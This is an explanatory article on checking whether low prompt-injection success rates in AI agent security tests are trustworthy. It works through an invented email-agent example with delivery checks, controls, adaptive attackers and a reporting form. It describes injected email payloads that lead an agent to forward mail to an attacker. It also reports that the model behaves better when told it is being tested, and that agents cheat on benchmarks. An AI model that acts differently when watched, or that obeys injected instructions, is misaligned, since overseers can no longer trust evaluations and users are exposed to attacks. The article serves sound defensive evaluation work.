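If no attack succeeds in $n$ independent trials, the highest true rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 43 trials this is 6.7%, or 8.2% with a slightly more cautious two-sided 95% interval. If an ablation finds no successful attacks in 43 trials with the defence and none in 43 without it, the undefended success rate could still be 7 or 8%, and the defence could be preventing all of those attacks.

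Only attacks that arrive count as trials in the formula. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* audited a benchmark in which 39 of 43 payloads never arrived. If none of the other four had succeeded, the result would have ruled out only success rates above 53%.

An attack success rate of zero is more informative when the same attacks succeed without the defence. In a separate experiment, Li, Wang and colleagues gave an adaptive attacker up to 50 tries at each of 30 AgentDojo cases. It succeeded in 21 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE. The true rate against PACE could still be as high as 11.4%, but the undefended result shows that the attacks worked and that the scorer could detect them. The researchers chose only attacks whose goals fell outside what the user had authorised, so the result does not cover attacks that misuse an authorised action.

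### When an ablation misleads

Removing or changing a component can break the agent, which then looks safe because it does nothing. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, tested a system that controls which options an AI agent can present to a decision-maker. Attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time against the full system and 0% against two of the altered versions, whose requirements were so strict that they blocked every run.

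Bounite and Iklassov had a similar accident. They launched four runs with the wrong version of the program that sends requests to the model. The model server rejected all 400 requests in each run, and ASB reported an ASR of 0% every time. They recommend recording such cases as inconclusive and reporting how often the agent made any tool call. Checking for tool calls changed their view of one real defence, a warning placed around the user's task. The warning lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's ASR by about 25 points, but in 76 of the 110 cases where it stopped an attack, the agent made no tool call. The warning did more than make the agent passive, because the ASR also fell from 32.8% to 11.9% among the cases in which the agent still acted.

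Weak attacks can make necessary components look unnecessary. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence that tries to determine whether untrusted text caused a tool call. Its ablation changed one design choice at a time and used a single fixed attack. The attack success rate was zero for the standard version and at most 0.43% for four of the five variants. It was 12.17% for the fifth, which weakened the untrusted text less before checking its influence. The paper concludes that each core component is necessary, but for most of them the evidence is a change in how many tasks were completed, because the attack was too weak to show whether they also improve security. Repeating the ablation with an attack adapted to each variant would test whether they do.

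Some protections are dangerous to remove. Connecting a hacking exercise to the internet would show how much its isolation had been preventing, but the incidents at the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular show that this could harm people outside the test. Testers can use a simulated internet instead, but a capable model may recognise the simulation, and that recognition would then replace isolation as an incidental protection.

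Other protections, such as an agent's lack of skill, can't be switched off. Substituting a more capable model may also change how readily the agent obeys strangers. Testers can better isolate the effect of skill by keeping the same model and having a program finish the attacker's task once the agent has started it. The difference between the resulting attack success rate and the ordinary one estimates how much harm the agent's lack of skill prevented.

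## A sequence of checks, worked through on one evaluation

Suppose a company sells an agent that reads and answers its customers' email. A filter deletes suspected instructions from incoming messages before the model reads them. To test the agent, the company builds a simulated office, combines 40 user tasks with ten attacker goals, and runs each of the 400 pairs once with a fixed payload. The scorer records 12 successful attacks, so the company reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 3% and credits the filter.

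The company and its figures are invented, but the faults in its test resemble ones researchers have found in real tests. The checks are ordered roughly by how much work they take, starting with the least.

### Reading the logs

The logs of the 400 runs already exist, so the testers only need to read them to check delivery. They search the raw tool results, before the filter acts on them. If they searched the text the model received, they would count every payload the filter deleted as a failed delivery.

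They find the payload in 280 runs. The 120 runs without it come from 12 of the 40 user tasks, with ten runs each. In eight of those tasks, the agent answered without opening the message that contained the payload. In the other four, the scaffold cut off a long attachment before the payload. All 12 recorded successes are among the 280 runs with the payload, so the ASR for those runs is 4.3%. Missing payloads therefore explain little of the low rate. The filter may be the cause, but it could also be a faulty scorer, runs that ended early, an agent that performs tasks poorly, a weak attack, the agent recognizing the test or some setting.

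Kirgis and colleagues give four principles for reading logs:

- **Choose what the reading should establish.** If the aim is to find rare disasters, such as a deleted database, people can check each alarm by hand, so the search should above all avoid missing any. An estimate of how often something happens, or of its effect, needs more balanced errors.
- **Confirm that the logs are complete enough.** The email testers need the tool results from before the filter, as well as the agent's instructions and actions.
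- **Validate the labels.** The testers write a rubric for the behaviour they are looking for, then compare its results with human judgements on logs they did not use to write it.
- **Relate the labels to the outcomes.** If agents cheated only in runs they failed anyway, cheating did not raise the score. Causal claims need an experiment.

Their study of the airline benchmark, where half the tasks were faulty, followed this approach. The researchers looked for tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and on which more capable agents did relatively worse. Two language models then read the runs and the answer key, without seeing the score, and the researchers checked each task by hand. In nine of the 25 faulty tasks, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The models were better at finding candidates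 than at judging them. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, of which the researchers confirmed 23.

They applied their rubric only to failed runs, so they could find only faults that made agents look worse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) reports a fault in the same benchmark that made agents look better. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, because some requests were impossible and doing nothing counted as correct. Anyone checking a low ASR should therefore start with the runs that the scorer marked as safe.

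*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests reading runs that hit a limit or a tool error, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. It also reports that searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed many refusals, because models phrase refusals in many ways. For large collections of logs, NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three language models review each log against a rubric and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The system reports cases with an average rating of at least 5.

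Kirgis and colleagues argue that all this reading is necessary because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find in a long task, though they accept that a better benchmark could replace it in theory. In the email test, a check before the first run could have caught the four attachments that were too long, but it would have been hard to predict which messages the agent would skip.

They also argue that a test is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, which depends on how the agent reached the outcome. This is their answer to the view that only outcomes matter and that an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has therefore still succeeded.

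### Positive and negative controls

A laboratory that tests swabs for a virus also tests a positive control, which is a sample known to contain the virus, and a negative control, which is a sample of clean water. If the positive control comes back negative, the test has failed to detect the virus, and the laboratory shouldn't trust its other negative results. If the negative control comes back positive, something has probably contaminated the equipment.

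Epidemiologists often look in existing data for a negative control, which is a comparison where the suspected cause could have had no effect. For example, older people who got a flu vaccine died less often in winter than those who did not, but they also died less often in the months before flu season, when the vaccine could not yet have helped. Part of the apparent benefit therefore came from differences between the groups, such as healthier people getting vaccinated more often.

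Both kinds of control work for agents. A run with no payload is the equivalent of the clean water. For an epidemiologist's control, the testers could put payloads in calendar invitations, which the company's filter does not scan. If switching the filter on appeared to stop those attacks too, something else must have changed at the same time.

For the positive control, the email testers write a script that attempts each of the ten attacker goals without a model. Zhu and colleagues recommend a similar program, an automatic solver, to show that a benchmark's tasks are set up correctly. The scorer records success on only eight of the ten goals. One of the other two is to delete a backup folder that doesn't exist in the simulated office, so the testers drop its 28 delivered trials, leaving 252. The scorer misses the other goal, creating a rule that forwards all future mail to the attacker, because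 it checks only the sent folder. The saved logs show that the agent created this rule in nine trials, and counting these trials raises the successes from 12 to 21.

For the negative control, the testers run the 40 user tasks with no payload, and the scorer reports one attack. The user had asked the agent to send invoices to an outside accountant, and the scorer counted any invoice sent outside as theft. One of the original 12 successes was the same false alarm. The ASR is now 20 out of 252, or 7.9%, and a faulty scorer is much less likely to explain the remaining successes.

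### Unfinished runs and missing skills

Of the 232 trials still marked as safe, 32 ended early. Twenty reached the test's limit of 15 steps, and a busy server returned an error in the other 12. The ASR could be anywhere from 7.9%, if all 32 attacks would have failed, to 20.6%, if all would have succeeded. The testers rerun these trials with the 50 steps that the real product allows, and eight of the attacks succeed. The total is now 28 successful attacks in 252 trials, or 11.1%, with no unfinished runs.

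To check whether the agent lacks the skill to do harm, the evaluators give it a harmless twin of each of the 252 trials. In each twin, the user asks for the ordinary task and a safe version of the attacker's goal, such as forwarding a newsletter to a colleague. The agent completes 210 of the twins. All 28 successful attacks are in the trials matching those 210, so the attack success rate there is 13.3%. Lack of skill could be hiding harm in the other 42 trials, but even if a more skilled agent did harm in all of them, the rate over all 252 would be 27.8%. So lack of skill can't be the main reason most attacks fail. A weak attack, the model's recognition of the test, the settings and the filter are still possible reasons.

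### Stronger attacks and signs of a test

The next checks need many runs, so the testers draw a random sample of 60 scenarios from the 210. The original payload had succeeded in eight of these. When they try it ten times in each scenario, it succeeds at least once in 14 (23%). They then use an attacking model to rewrite the payload after each failure, with up to 20 tries per scenario, and the attack succeeds in 33 (55%). If the scenarios are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that last rate is about 42 to 67%.

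The 55% counts scenarios in which any of 20 tries worked, so it isn't comparable with the earlier single-try rates. A payload may also have worked once by luck. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) warns about a related problem in capability tests, where testers tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. To check for luck, the email testers freeze the best payload for each scenario and run it five more times. The payloads succeed in 120 of these 300 runs, or 40%, so the weakness of the original attack was a major reason for the low rate. The later checks use the same payloads so that only one thing changes at a time.

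The logs also contain signs of a test. Every address ends in "example.com", and one error message mentions a folder called "eval". This can happen in published benchmarks too. Dubois and colleagues note that error messages in AgentHarm exposed a path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers discovered only later. The email testers run the frozen payloads in three altered versions of the office, 300 runs each:

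| Version of the office | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original | 40% |
| With a sentence announcing a safety test | 28% |
| With a neutral sentence of the same length | 39% |
| With realistic addresses and no "eval" folder | 46% |

The announcement lowered the rate by 11 points compared with the neutral sentence. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval is about 3 to 19 points, so this model probably behaves better when told it is being tested. There is weaker evidence that signs of a test in the original office also lowered the rate. Removing them raised it by six points, with an interval from −2 to 14. Signs that nobody noticed in the realistic office may still be lowering the rate. The testers use the realistic office from here on.

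### Removing the filter and a suspect setting

Reading the failed attacks turns up another possible reason for the low rate. The system prompt tells the agent to ask the user about anything unusual. The test has no simulated user, so each question ends the run, and the scorer marks it as safe. Customers can turn this instruction off in the product's overnight mode. The testers remove the filter, then the instruction, then both, again with 300 runs for each combination:

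| | Agent asks about unusual actions | Agent never asks |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 46% | 71% |
| Without the filter | 55% | 84% |

Removing the filter adds 9 points, and removing the instruction adds 25. The instruction, a single line of the prompt, therefore had a larger effect than the filter, which the company had credited. How much this line protects real customers depends on how they answer the agent's questions.

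The table somewhat understates the filter's effect, because the attacking model had developed its payloads against the filter. So the testers also run the original payloads without the filter, in the original office, on all 210 scenarios. The payloads succeed in 65 (31.0%), compared with 13.3% with the filter. The filter therefore stops more than half of the original attacks but only about a sixth of the attacks adapted to it. It helps, but much less than the 3% figure suggested.

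### What existing guidance asks for

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues covers task validity (whether an agent can succeed only if it has the ability under test), outcome validity (whether the score reflects success) and reporting. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found task validity flaws in seven, outcome validity flaws in seven, and reporting limitations in all ten.

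NIST AI 800-2 is a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. NIST announced it as an initial public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. In July, the International Network, a group of government bodies that includes the US and the UK, still cited the initial draft in its guidance for independent testers.

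| Guidance | Checks it asks for |
|---|---|
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | An automatic solver as a positive control; detecting service failures and stopping the run; inspecting odd results in pilot runs; evidence that a model used as a judge is accurate |
| NIST AI 800-2, initial draft | Debugging; documented settings, including the number of trials; statistical uncertainty; claims limited to what was tested; sharing logs, as an emerging practice |
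| International Network | Small trial runs first; complete logs; reading failed and odd runs; comparing automatic scores with human ones; reporting any signs that the model recognised the test; stating which safeguards were on |

The middle row relies on Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The comment objects that the draft treats repeated trials as a setting to balance against cost, and argues that they should be a basic requirement because a single run can't show whether an agent is reliable. This seems right for a security test, since an attacker can often try again.

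All three documents deal mainly with tests of what a model can do. The International Network says that many of its practices also apply to agents, but it leaves agent tests and attacks by testers outside its scope. A company with an email agent would therefore have to add an adaptive attacker itself. The Network also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These are standards for the result, and testers still need to choose checks that meet them.

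NIST has since issued drafts on other kinds of evaluation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft with a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own assessments. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces another draft on uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's ability to carry out tasks. Comments on the uplift draft are open until 22 February 2027.

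### Cost and who should run the checks

The checks on delivery, controls and unfinished runs take 72 new agent runs and raise the measured rate from 3% to 11.1%. The harmless twins take another 252. The stronger attack takes up to 2,040 runs, the check on signs of a test takes 900, and removing the filter and the instruction takes 1,110. The total is up to about 4,400 runs, or 11 times the size of the original test.

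A company that spent a fixed budget on 4,400 more runs of the original test would mostly have measured the same misleading 3% more precisely. Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs.

Testers don't always need the whole sequence. If the company had promised its customers an ASR below 5%, it could stop at 11.1% and fix the product. The more demanding checks are necessary only if it still wants to claim that the agent is safe. The International Network leaves open which practices testers with few resources should put first. When the ASR is low, starting with delivery and controls seems best, because they take little effort to check and a failure in either can invalidate everything else.

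The developer is best placed to run the early checks, since it has the logs and can repair the scorer. Outsiders should also be able to repeat them. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release logs routinely, with restricted access where privacy or trade secrets require it.

Independent testers are better placed to write the attacks, because a developer can't train its model on payloads it has never seen. NIST has started a programme that applies this principle by testing models on data withheld from them. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will initially focus on models that process images and text, so it won't yet help the email company. Customers should help choose which settings to remove, since they know whether they will leave the agent working overnight.

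### A reporting form

A short form can give readers what they need to judge an ASR. Here it is for the email agent:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The filter stops over half of the original attacks and about a sixth of attacks adapted to it |
| System | Versions of the model, scaffold and filter; limit of 50 steps; instruction to ask about unusual actions tested on and off |
| Delivery | Payload reached the filter in 280 of 400 trials |
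| Positive control | 8 of 10 goals recorded; one scoring rule repaired, one impossible goal dropped |
| Negative control | 1 false alarm in 40 runs without a payload; corrected |
| Unfinished runs | 32, all rerun |
| Harmless twins | 210 of 252 completed |
| Original attack, one try | 13.3% with the filter, 31.0% without (210 scenarios) |
| Adaptive attack, up to 20 tries | Succeeded in 33 of 60 scenarios |
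| Adapted payloads, one try | With the filter: 46% if the agent may ask, 71% if not. Without it: 55% and 84% |
| Recognition of the test | Announcing a test lowered the ASR by 11 points; unprompted recognition uncertain |
| Not tested | Real users' answers to the agent's questions; other places for the 120 undelivered payloads |
| Logs | Where to find them and who may read them |
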